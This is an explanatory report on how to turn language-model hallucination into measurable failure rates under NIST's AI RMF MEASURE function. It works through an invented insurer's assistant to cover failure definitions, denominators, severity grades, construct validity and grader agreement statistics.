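# Turning AI risks such as hallucination into measurable failure rates under NIST's MEASURE function

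## What NIST's MEASURE function asks for and what it leaves open

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023 for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. One of its four functions, MEASURE, covers choosing metrics, running evaluations, tracking risks over time, and checking how well the metrics work.

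Hallucination, in which a language model writes fluent, confident text that is false, is probably the best known of these risks. A failure rate is the number of outputs that failed divided by the total number of outputs of the same kind. To calculate one, an organisation needs a written rule for what counts as a failure, and to act on it, the organisation needs to decide how high a rate it will accept. NIST supplies neither the rule nor the acceptable rate, and an organisation can complete MEASURE without settling either.

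Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers 10,000 customer questions a month from its policy documents. The insurer wants to follow NIST's guidance, and its managers want to know how often the assistant is wrong.

### The framework and its draft successor

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), applies to any sector and any use, which explains a good deal of its vagueness. It has four functions:

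- GOVERN concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its lines of responsibility, its attitude to risk.
- MAP concerns context: what the system is for, who will use it, what could go wrong.
- MEASURE concerns the analysis and testing of the risks that MAP turned up.
- MANAGE concerns the response. The organisation can reduce a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it.

In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST says users may apply the functions in any order once governance is in place, though it expects most users to start with MAP. It also says the actions are not a checklist.

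NIST is preparing to replace version 1.0 of the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The agency has still kept building on version 1.0, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists an April 2026 concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies have used in place of "AI" since Executive Order 14434 of autumn 2026. The bank regulator OCC (2026) applies it even to ordinary systems such as fraud detection and customer service.

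The announcement's one-line summary mentions no changes to MEASURE. A picture caption still lists the four old function names, but that is weak evidence that the subcategories under them remain. Subcategory numbers such as 2.5 and 2.13 come from version 1.0, so anyone who writes them into a policy should check them against the draft. According to a notice on NIST's *Measure* page, NIST will revise the Playbook, its online collection of suggested tactics, only after it has revised the framework.

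### Risk, and what MAP hands over

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, without specifying how to combine them. The two are usually multiplied, so a failure rate provides only one of the two factors needed to calculate risk.

In an invented example, 200 of the 10,000 answers the insurer's assistant gives each month are wrong, a failure rate of 2 per cent. In 190 of them, the assistant gets a branch's opening hours wrong, which costs perhaps $2 each time. In the other 10, it tells customers that their policy covers something it does not, which costs perhaps $5,000 each time. The monthly cost is $380 for the opening-hours errors and $50,000 for the coverage errors. Almost all the risk therefore comes from the coverage errors, which make up one answer in a thousand and only 5 per cent of the failures.

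MAP provides the consequences half of the calculation. The organisation documents the system's purpose, users and intended setting under subcategory 1.1. Subcategory 3.2 covers the potential financial and non-financial losses from errors, and 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, estimated from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. The insurer would record that customers read the answers directly, without a clerk, and that a customer who wrongly believes their policy covers floods may not buy flood insurance.

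Risk tolerance also belongs under MAP. Subcategory 1.5 is one sentence stating that the organisation determines and documents its tolerances. NIST defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve one's objectives, but its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The organisation should follow any limit set by law or industry rules, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance for itself. NIST concedes that in contexts where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

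### The four categories of MEASURE

MEASURE 1 covers the choice of methods and metrics. Under subcategory 1.1, the organisation picks metrics for its risks, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure. This covers both technical limits, as when an insurer cannot tell whether an answer about an ambiguous clause is right, and budget decisions, as when it will not pay someone to read answers. As worded, the subcategory requires only documentation in either case. That documentation should include NIST's caution that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is low or high.

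MEASURE 2, the longest category, covers the evaluations themselves. Subcategory 2.5 calls for showing that the system is valid and reliable, and for recording how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. If the insurer's own staff wrote tidy test questions, the results would come with a warning that customers misspell things, leave out their policy type and ask three questions at once. Subcategory 2.3 allows qualitative as well as quantitative measurement, so MEASURE does not strictly require a number.

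Subcategory 2.6 is harder to satisfy with a written description alone. It requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". To make that comparison, the insurer has to supply two quantities, the measured risk and the tolerance.

MEASURE 3 covers tracking risks over time, including risks that are hard to assess with current techniques (3.2). It also includes channels through which users can report problems and appeal outcomes, with the reports feeding into the metrics (3.3). MEASURE 4 covers feedback on the measurements. Under 4.2, domain experts help judge whether the results show that the system performs consistently as intended. For the insurer, the obvious expert is a claims handler, who will notice when an answer marked "correct" quotes the right clause from the wrong year's policy.

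NIST also wants test results to come with measures of uncertainty, comparisons with benchmarks and formal reports, and it favours independent review. This is all sound advice, but a competent testing team would want these things anyway. They are part of good measurement in general and would apply about as well to a bridge inspection as to a chatbot.

### Confabulation and its three forms

One would expect the detail to arrive in the companion document on generative AI, and some of it does. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1 and better known as the Generative AI Profile, lists twelve risks that generative systems create or make worse. Hallucination is the second on the list, under the name "confabulation". Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. (It is not obvious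 that "confabulation", a term from psychiatry, does any better.)

NIST's short definition is the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. A longer passage then widens it, and the widened version covers three different things:

- *False content.* The assistant tells a customer that the law allows 60 days to appeal against a rejected claim, and the law allows 30. To catch this, a checker needs the law.
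- *Departure from the input.* The policy document puts the excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays, at $500. The assistant says $250. To catch this, a checker needs the document.
- *Self-contradiction.* The assistant says early in a conversation that the policy covers burst pipes, and later that it does not. The transcript is enough to show that something is wrong, though not which statement is the wrong one.

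An answer can match the input and still be false. Suppose the insurer raised the excess to $750 last month and nobody updated the document. The answer "$500" matches the input but is false, while "$750" is true but departs from the input. A team that grades against the documents and a team that grades against the facts will disagree about both answers, and each can quote NIST's definition in support.

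The word "confidently" is also a source of ambiguity. It appears in the short definition, but NIST does not repeat it when it adds departures from the input and self-contradictions. The definition does not settle whether the assistant is confabulating if it writes "I think the excess is $250, but please check your policy". The answer could change a failure rate substantially, because a developer can make a model hedge more without making it more accurate.

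NIST is clearer about the causes of hallucination. Language models predict the next word from the statistics of their training data, and statistically plausible text can be true or false. NIST expects the problem to be worst with open-ended prompts that call for long answers, and in fields that demand expertise or a lot of context. It also notes that a model may invent reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer, which makes a false answer easier to trust. NIST says only that the scale of the downstream harm is difficult to estimate.

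### The ten suggested actions

The second half of the Profile is a set of tables. Each row contains a numbered suggested action, tagged with one or more of the twelve risks. Ten of the MEASURE actions are tagged "Confabulation". The right-hand column below, which this report adds, lists what the insurer would still have to work out.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
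| MS-2.3-001 | Consider how a model scores on benchmarks before adapting it | Which benchmarks, and what score rules a model out |
| MS-2.3-002 | Evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods | Which methods are valid for questions about insurance policies |
| MS-2.3-004 | Use a purpose-built testing environment, such as NIST's Dioptra | Which questions to run in it |
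| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments | How many questions are enough, and where to get them |
| MS-2.5-003 | Review sources and citations in outputs, before release and afterwards | When a citation counts as wrong |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor outputs, and repair errors when it detects anomalies, threats and impacts | What counts as an error |
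| MS-2.9-001 | Apply and document techniques for explaining a model's outputs | How an explanation bears on whether an answer is true |
| MS-2.13-001 | Model the measurement error of each pre-release metric, and show that the metric captures the intended concept | The metric |
| MS-3.2-001 | Establish processes for identifying emergent risks, including outside consultation | Whom to ask, and how often |
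| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate performance in real-world scenarios | Which outputs to grade, and by what rule |

MS-2.5-003, on citations, is the most concrete of the ten, but even there the missing rule can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose the insurer reviews 200 answers. In 4 of them the assistant cites a clause that does not exist, and in another 18 the clause exists but does not support the answer. Two reviewers could both carry out the action as written, yet one who counts only invented clauses would report a failure rate of 2 per cent, while one who also counts unsupported answers would report 11 per cent.

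MS-2.9-001 differs from the others because the techniques it lists can help an engineer find out why the assistant confuses two policies, but not how often it does so. They include counterfactual prompts (changing one detail of the question to see whether the answer changes) and gradient-based attributions (working out which parts of the input influenced the output most).

MS-2.13-001 comes closest to what a statistician would ask for. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a metric captures the concept it is meant to measure. For instance, the share of answers that carry a citation is easy to compute but would be a poor measure of confabulation, since a model can cite a real clause and misreport it. But the action is written for organisations that already have a metric to validate.

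None of the ten falls under MEASURE 1, the category for choosing metrics. An organisation that filters the tables by the tag "Confabulation" will also miss some of the most useful rows, such as the suggestions to compare outputs with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001) and to use fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003). Both are under MAP, and NIST tags them "Information Integrity" instead.

### No metric, no test set, no threshold

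The insurer could carry out all ten actions in good faith and still not know how many of last month's 10,000 answers were wrong. It would have benchmark scores for its chosen model, reviewed citations, attribution charts and the minutes of a meeting with outside experts.

NIST does give specifics for some risks. For harmful bias, the Profile names benchmarks, including Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It also suggests estimating how common denigrating content is in a live system by sampling the traffic and having people label it by hand. This method produces a failure rate, and it would work for false answers about insurance too. But NIST tags it for bias and hateful content, and offers no equivalent for confabulation.

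NIST also calls for thresholds without specifying them. Under GOVERN, action GV-1.3-002 is to establish "minimum thresholds" for performance and use them when approving a release. Under MANAGE, action MG-3.2-009 is to retrain or retire pre-trained models that perform outside "defined limits". Both actions are tagged "Confabulation", but neither includes a number or a method for choosing one.

There is a decent case for this restraint. A false sentence from a tool that drafts short stories is usually harmless, but the same sentence in a summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, so no single acceptable rate would suit both uses. NIST also points to a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk and to the danger that people will game or oversimplify an official metric, so endorsing one hallucination benchmark in 2023 would probably have been a mistake.

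That case is much stronger for thresholds than for the rest, because tolerance depends on context. NIST could have published worked examples of a failure rule, or a procedure for drawing and grading a sample, without telling anyone what rate to accept. The agency seems to consider at least part of this work unfinished, since the roadmap accompanying version 1.0 lists benchmarks, standardised evaluation methods and guidance on developing reasonable risk tolerances among its priorities.

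For now the insurer has to write the failure rule and the tolerance itself, starting with the rule. NIST observes that poorly defined failures are difficult to measure. Setting a limit on them is just as difficult, because the insurer cannot sensibly choose between 1 per cent and 5 per cent before it knows which answers count as failures.

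## Writing a condition that says when an output has failed

The insurer's failure condition has to let a grader decide whether a given output has failed. The managers' complaint that the assistant "makes things up" is too vague for that. It could refer to an invented clause, an outdated limit or a correct answer with a bad citation, so two graders who each interpret it on their own will get different counts.

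### From a worry to a number

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of their frameworks to generative AI. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. For the insurer, that is every way in which an answer could be "made up".
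- The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition that connects the term to something observable, for instance "an answer that states a coverage limit that differs from the customer's policy document".
- The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the numbers. It includes the graders, their written guidelines and the rule for adding up their verdicts.
- The *measurements* are the results, such as 200 failures in 10,000 answers.

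A failure condition belongs to the second level. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often skip it and go straight from the background concept to an instrument. They cite two tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose broad definitions left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

Keeping the levels separate also makes disagreements easier to resolve. If a claims handler thinks an answer with the right limit but the wrong clause number should pass, the dispute is about the definition, and the handler can take part without knowing about software. If everyone accepts the definition but the graders still miss half the wrong limits, the instrument needs fixing. In practice, the work moves back and forth between definition and instrument, since a good definition may turn out to be impractical to apply.

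### One word for several concepts

Researchers use "hallucination" about as loosely as the insurer's managers do. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

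Researchers can disagree about whether the same output is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

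Most of the confusion is about the first of these. *Factuality* is agreement with facts about the world, and *groundedness* is support in the documents the system was given. Suppose the insurer's assistant writes, "Your policy covers water damage up to $10,000."

- The sentence is true but ungrounded if the customer's limit really is $10,000 and the assistant's documents never mention water damage. The model has produced a common figure that happens to be right.
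- The sentence is grounded but false if, as with the outdated excess earlier, the assistant's copy of the policy still gives $10,000 and the real limit is now $8,000.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes a podcast host who blogged about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that did not exist. A day later, the AI-written summary above Google's search results used that false post as its source and ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists.

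Lack of support seems to be much more common. The start-up Oumi checked 1,609 of these summaries, and *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91 per cent contained the right answer, but only 39 per cent were both right and free of claims that went beyond the cited sources. In the 52 per cent that were right but included an unsupported claim, that claim may have been an extra detail and not the answer itself. Oumi sells tools for checking such claims, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

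Some researchers would keep factuality out of the definition altogether. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, count an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with material the model has had access to. An *intrinsic* hallucination conflicts with the input, and an *extrinsic* one is inconsistent with the training data. They give three examples:

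- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this is false, since Paris has hosted the Games, but it fits the training data and so is not a hallucination.
- A user supplies a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers "Paris", which is true and an intrinsic hallucination.
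- A user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. This is an extrinsic hallucination.

Another taxonomy, *HAD* (2025), counts both factual errors and departures from the context as hallucinations, which would include the Tokyo answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) agrees with *HalluLens*.

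The distinction in *HalluLens* is useful to a developer because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invention but doesn't add knowledge, as giving it fresh documents would. The distinction is less useful to the insurer, which bought its model and cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues cannot inspect it for most models either, so they build their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the models trained on it. A customer who receives an outdated limit is also no better off if the error matches the training data.

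More recently, Kim and colleagues divided confident errors into two kinds. They reword the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a confident wrong answer, it is a "confabulation", a term NIST uses much more broadly. The distinction helps engineers choose a remedy, since the fixes they tested worked far better on semantic illusions. But both kinds are failures for the insurer, because a customer usually asks only once.

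### Whose harm, and compared with what

Which errors the insurer should count depends on whom it is trying to protect, so none of these definitions settles the question. If the assistant understates a limit, the customer may claim too little and the insurer saves money, so a rule based on the insurer's losses would miss the error. If the assistant repeats an error from an outdated document, a rule based on the model's behaviour would not count it. The insurer decides to count errors that could harm customers, including those that are the fault of whoever maintains the documents.

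That decision mostly determines the reference for checking an answer. For coverage, the reference is the policy document in force for that customer on the day of the question, even if it differs from the assistant's copy or from what the model learned about insurance in training. For appeal deadlines and branch hours, it is the current law and the insurer's own records.

### Claims, answers and conversations

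The unit of analysis is whatever passes or fails, such as a single claim, a whole answer, a conversation or a decision. The choice of unit can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about 33 per cent of answers contain at least one error.

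The figure also rises with the number of claims per answer, from about 10 per cent with 5 claims to about 64 per cent with 50. A developer can also lower the error rate per claim by padding answers. If one claim in 10 is wrong, the rate is 10 per cent, and adding 10 true but useless claims halves it, though the customer still gets the same error.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a model that picks up the wrong policy will probably get several claims wrong at once. The share of 20-claim answers containing an error could range from 2 per cent, if every claim in those answers were wrong, to 40 per cent, if each had only one error. The insurer needs to know how the errors cluster to convert between the per-claim and per-answer rates.

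OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports errors by claim and by response. For the older model o3, 12.7 per cent of claims were incorrect, and 22.0 per cent of responses contained at least one *major* incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 per cent. These are reductions of about 65 and 78 per cent, and either could be reported as the improvement. The o3 responses averaged about nine claims each, so if errors were independent, around 70 per cent of responses would have contained at least one. The 22 per cent figure is much lower because it counts only major errors, and probably also because of some clustering of errors within responses.

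The insurer chooses the answer as its unit because that is what a customer reads and acts on. Its engineers can still count the individual claims in an answer when they want to find out what went wrong.

### The denominator

A failure rate also needs a stated population. In the earlier example, 10 of the month's 10,000 answers promised cover that did not exist, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If only 500 of the questions were about coverage, the rate among those is 2 per cent. A manager comparing the assistant with a call centre that handles only coverage questions needs the second figure.

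Wallach and colleagues advise choosing the population to suit the reason for measuring. Typical use is right for estimating what an ordinary user will meet, and deliberately hostile use may be better for developing defences. One test set in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates there do not represent average traffic. For something closer to average traffic, it forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. A Google spokesperson similarly objected that Oumi's study, which took its questions from a set of difficult factual questions called SimpleQA, did not reflect what people actually search for.

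Denominators are also easy to get wrong when repeating someone else's figures. According to the Miami Herald article, correct answers were ungrounded 37 per cent of the time in October and 56 per cent in February. Webb gives the same percentages for a comparison of 158 questions, but as shares of *all* the summaries, correct or not. Among correct summaries, the ungrounded shares would be about 42 and 60 per cent. Unless the newspaper was working from other data, it reported Webb's percentages with the wrong denominator.

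### Severity

To keep wrong closing times apart from wrong coverage limits, the insurer, which is invented along with its figures, uses two severity grades:

- A failure is **serious** if a customer who acted on the answer could lose $100 or more, or could lose a legal right such as the right to appeal.
- Any other failure is **minor**.

The $100 threshold is arbitrary, but graders can apply it, unlike "significant harm". An answer with several failures counts once, under the grade for its most serious failure.

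*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) objects that such labels classify the text without accounting for the reader. A hedged error that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. The criticism is fair, but the insurer seldom learns what a customer did next. It can ask a claims handler what would happen if the customer believed the answer, so the grades measure potential harm.

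### Abstentions and omissions

An abstention is an output in which the assistant declines to answer or says that it does not know. Suppose the insurer's engineers make the assistant more cautious, and it now declines 2,000 of the 10,000 questions and gets 160 of the other 8,000 wrong. Failures have fallen from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent of all outputs, but the answers it gives are no more accurate, because it still gets 2 per cent of the questions it attempts wrong.

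The insurer includes abstentions in the denominator but does not count them as failures, and it always reports the abstention rate beside the failure rate. It also records whether the policy document contained the answer, because declining to answer is appropriate only when the document did not.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues would put "I'm not sure, but maybe $15,000" in the same category as "I don't know". Liu and colleagues would exclude a claim that something is "likely" from their definition unless it came with something falsifiable, such as a probability of 70 per cent. The insurer is stricter and fails any answer that gives a wrong figure, hedged or not, because a customer may well remember the figure and forget the warning. Graders tag hedged answers so that anyone who disagrees with this rule can recalculate the failure rate.

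Most definitions of hallucination don't cover omissions. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, for example, an output counts as a hallucination only if it contains at least one false claim. "Your policy covers burst pipes" may be a fair summary of a clause but still mislead someone whose home has stood empty all winter, if it leaves out an exclusion for unoccupied homes. The insurer therefore needs a separate condition for omissions. It must be narrow, or every answer that didn't recite the whole policy would fail.

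### The insurer's five conditions

The examples below concern an invented customer. Clause 12 of the policy limits water damage claims to $10,000, and clause 14 excludes burst pipes in a home left empty for more than 30 days. The law allows 30 days to appeal a rejected claim. An answer fails if it meets any one of the conditions.

| The answer fails if it … | Passing output | Failing output | Grade |
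|---|---|---|---|
| 1. states a coverage limit, excess or exclusion that differs from the customer's policy document | "Your policy covers water damage up to $10,000." | "Your policy covers water damage up to $15,000." | Serious |
| 2. cites a clause that does not exist or does not support the statement | "Clause 12 sets your water damage limit at $10,000." | "Clause 21 sets your water damage limit at $10,000." (Clause 21 is about theft.) | Minor |
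| 3. gives a law, deadline, procedure or contact detail that is false on the day of the answer | "You have 30 days to appeal." | "You have 60 days to appeal." | Serious |
| 4. leaves out a policy condition that could reverse the answer to the customer's question | "Your policy covers burst pipes, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days." | "Your policy covers burst pipes." | Serious |
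| 5. contradicts an earlier answer in the same conversation without correcting it | "I gave you the wrong time earlier. The branch closes at 5 pm." | "The branch closes at 5 pm." (The assistant earlier gave 6 pm.) | Minor |

The grades belong to the examples, not to the conditions. A wrong branch telephone number would fail condition 3 and be minor.

Condition 2 settles the ambiguity in NIST's suggestion to review citations by failing outputs that cite either invented or irrelevant clauses. Condition 5 fails the statement that the branch closes at 5 pm, even though it is true. The insurer accepts this because the customer now has two closing times and can't tell which is correct.

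### Whether the number deserves its name

Graders could apply these conditions perfectly and still produce a rate that doesn't measure the risk that worries the managers, in which case the metric would lack construct validity. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal assessments of construct validity began in psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality. NIST applies the idea to AI in its Playbook, where it warns about stand-in measures for qualities such as honesty and "hireability".

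Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The failures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | How the insurer's metric could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the measure looks reasonable to informed people | A claims handler notices that the grading guidelines never mention exclusions |
| Content | Whether it covers the important parts of the concept and combines them properly | The metric counts invented clauses and ignores wrong limits |
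| Convergent | Whether it agrees with trusted measures of the same concept | The automated rate is 1 per cent, and claims handlers find 6 per cent in the same answers |
| Discriminant | Whether it differs from measures of other concepts | The rate tracks the length of answers, whether or not they are correct |
| Hypothesis | Whether it confirms what people already know about the concept | Handlers know that the assistant confuses two similar policies, and the metric shows no difference |
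| Predictive | Whether it predicts related events outside the measure | Products with high failure rates attract no more complaints about wrong answers than the rest |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Engineers lower the rate by making the assistant decline hard questions |

Convergence is easiest to see with academic subjects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

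*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined detectors, which automatically flag hallucinated answers. The detectors performed well when researchers scored them with a metric based on word overlap between each answer and a reference answer. Their performance dropped steeply under a judge model that the researchers had validated against human judgements, which is a convergent failure of the overlap metric. Answer length alone could match some of the complex detectors, so those detectors may have been partly measuring length. Kim and colleagues also found a discriminant failure, in which the detectors they tested flagged open expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors.

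OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy-based scoreboards reward models for guessing, since a guess may be right but abstaining never earns a point. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of questions and o4-mini on 1 per cent, a difference that an accuracy score does not measure.

Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, but they want a higher standard where the stakes are higher and a fresh check whenever a measure moves to a new setting. For example, the insurer's $100 threshold may suit home insurance, but in life insurance almost any error about cover would be serious, so the grades would no longer separate the bad failures from the worst.

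## Outputs that graders cannot easily call right or wrong

The insurer's five conditions work well on short answers that each make one checkable claim. Real answers are often messier, so two careful graders can apply the same condition to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts, sometimes without either making a mistake.

### Where a written condition runs out

The most familiar difficulty is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. "Your excess is $500", "you pay the first $500 of any claim" and "we pay whatever is left after the first $500" all mean the same thing. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, note that the set of appropriate answers to a prompt is potentially infinite, so nobody can give graders a complete list. A program that compares words does worse than a person, because opposite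 answers such as "the policy covers flood damage" and "the policy does not cover flood damage" share most of their words.

The correct answer to a question can also change over time. The insurer's reference is the policy in force on the day of the question. If the excess has risen since then, a grader who checks an old answer about it against the current policy will fail an answer that was correct when it was given. The insurer can prevent this by storing the policy text with each answer.

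Answers are hard to grade as right or wrong when the facts are disputed. Suppose a policy covers "flood", and water backs up through a customer's drain. The insurer's lawyers say this isn't a flood, but an ombudsman has said it is. An unqualified "yes" or "no" would mislead the customer, and a grader employed by the insurer will probably favour the lawyers' reading.

Some answers mislead without containing a false sentence. A customer asks whether storm cover includes the garden fence, which the policy excludes, and the assistant replies that storm damage is among the most common claims the insurer pays. That is true, but the customer will conclude that the fence is covered. A grader who checks the answer sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. The answer fails condition 4, on omissions, but the grader will notice this only by considering what the customer would believe after reading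 it.

Condition 4 is hard to apply to other omissions. Suppose a customer asks how to appeal against a rejected claim, and the assistant describes the procedure correctly but omits the 30-day deadline. An answer fails this condition if it leaves out "a policy condition that could reverse the answer". One grader passes the answer because the deadline comes from the law rather than the policy, and the customer asked *how* to appeal. Another fails it because after 30 days the true answer is "you can't". The second grader has the stronger argument because the customer could lose a legal right, but the first has read the condition more literally.

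Opinion and fiction are hard to grade because truth isn't the right test for them. "Flood cover is good value" is neither true nor false, but graders can check the reason given for it, such as that the customer's street has flooded twice since 2010. An insurer's assistant may also produce fiction, for example by making up a claim number and a date when a customer asks for a sample complaint letter. The customer wanted an invented letter but may send it without noticing those details, so a sensible rule would pass the letter only if the assistant marks them as placeholders.

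Finally, an answer conveys confidence through its tone. "That's covered, no problem at all!" and "your policy appears to cover that" make the same claim, but a customer will rely on them differently. The insurer can measure the difference by asking people how confident each answer sounds. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), ten native speakers per language used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge, from the phrasing alone, how likely an AI model seemed to think its answer was correct. The insurer needs such ratings for the blocked drain, where the only error may be sounding certain, but not for wrong figures, which it fails whether or not the assistant hedges.

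### Using a language model to compare meanings

When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, grading software has to tell whether two texts mean the same thing. The best software for this is a language model, which is also the kind of system under test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) describes this circularity. Researchers can avoid it by restricting the task, for instance to multiple-choice questions that a simple program grades by comparing letters, but customers don't ask questions in that form.

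The circularity is less of a practical problem now than it was in 2024. A current model will easily classify the three sentences about the $500 excess as equivalent. The circularity still matters when the judge model and the assistant make the same mistake. If both treat "unoccupied" as meaning "unfurnished", the judge will pass answers it should fail. Judge models make other errors too, so the insurer needs people to grade some of the answers, and it needs to know how closely those people agree.

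### Measuring agreement

Suppose two claims handlers, Ana and Ben, separately grade 200 answers that a supervisor picked because they looked hard.

| | Ben fails it | Ben passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana fails it** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Ana passes it** | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| **Total** | 12 | 188 | 200 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which both graders give the same label. Here it is (4 + 180) / 200, or 92 per cent. A grader who passed every answer without reading it would score higher, agreeing with Ana on 188 of the 200, or 94 per cent.

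*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement one would expect if the two graders' verdicts were unrelated. Ana and Ben each fail 6 per cent of answers and pass 94 per cent. By chance they would both fail an answer 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time and both pass it 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time, so Pₑ is 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The grader who passes everything gets 0.

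Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If Ana and Ben had each failed half of the answers and still agreed on 92 per cent, kappa would be 0.84. *IDEA2* (2026) gives a real example, in which experts accepted or rejected questions that a structured database should be able to answer. In one project, the experts agreed 89.8 per cent of the time, and kappa for pairs of experts ranged from 0.017 to 0.422. In another, they agreed 90.0 per cent of the time, and kappa ranged from 0.772 to 1.000.

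James calls this the "kappa paradox" and describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. For Ana and Ben's 200 pairs of verdicts, AC1 is about 0.91, while kappa is 0.29. The lower figure is more useful to the insurer because it reflects how rarely the graders agreed on failures, which are what matter here. Of the 20 answers that at least one of them failed, both failed only 4.

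Ana and Ben would each report a failure rate of 6 per cent, even though they disagree about which answers fail. The combined rate is 2 per cent if an answer fails only when both of them fail it, and 10 per cent if it fails when either of them does.

James also warns that the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", rest on disputed thresholds, and recommends reporting a confidence interval. With so few failures, the 95 per cent interval for Ana and Ben runs from about 0.04 to 0.54, so their agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to respectable. The insurer should report the table of counts with whichever statistic it chooses. If it later adds graders, it can use Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with any number of graders and allows for answers that some of them did not see.

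### When disagreement is worth keeping

If Ben fails an answer because he opened the wrong year's policy, his disagreement with Ana is noise, and the insurer should remove it. If they disagree about the blocked drain, the policy itself is unclear. Customers will probably disagree about it too, so the insurer needs to know about the unclear wording, and forcing the graders to agree on a single verdict would hide it.

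The insurer can easily tell these cases apart by having the graders review the document together. If one of them realizes they missed a line, the disagreement was noise. If both have read the same line and still disagree, it probably wasn't. The insurer can also put a few old answers back in Ben's queue a month later. If he contradicts his earlier verdicts, his disagreements with Ana come partly from his own inconsistency.

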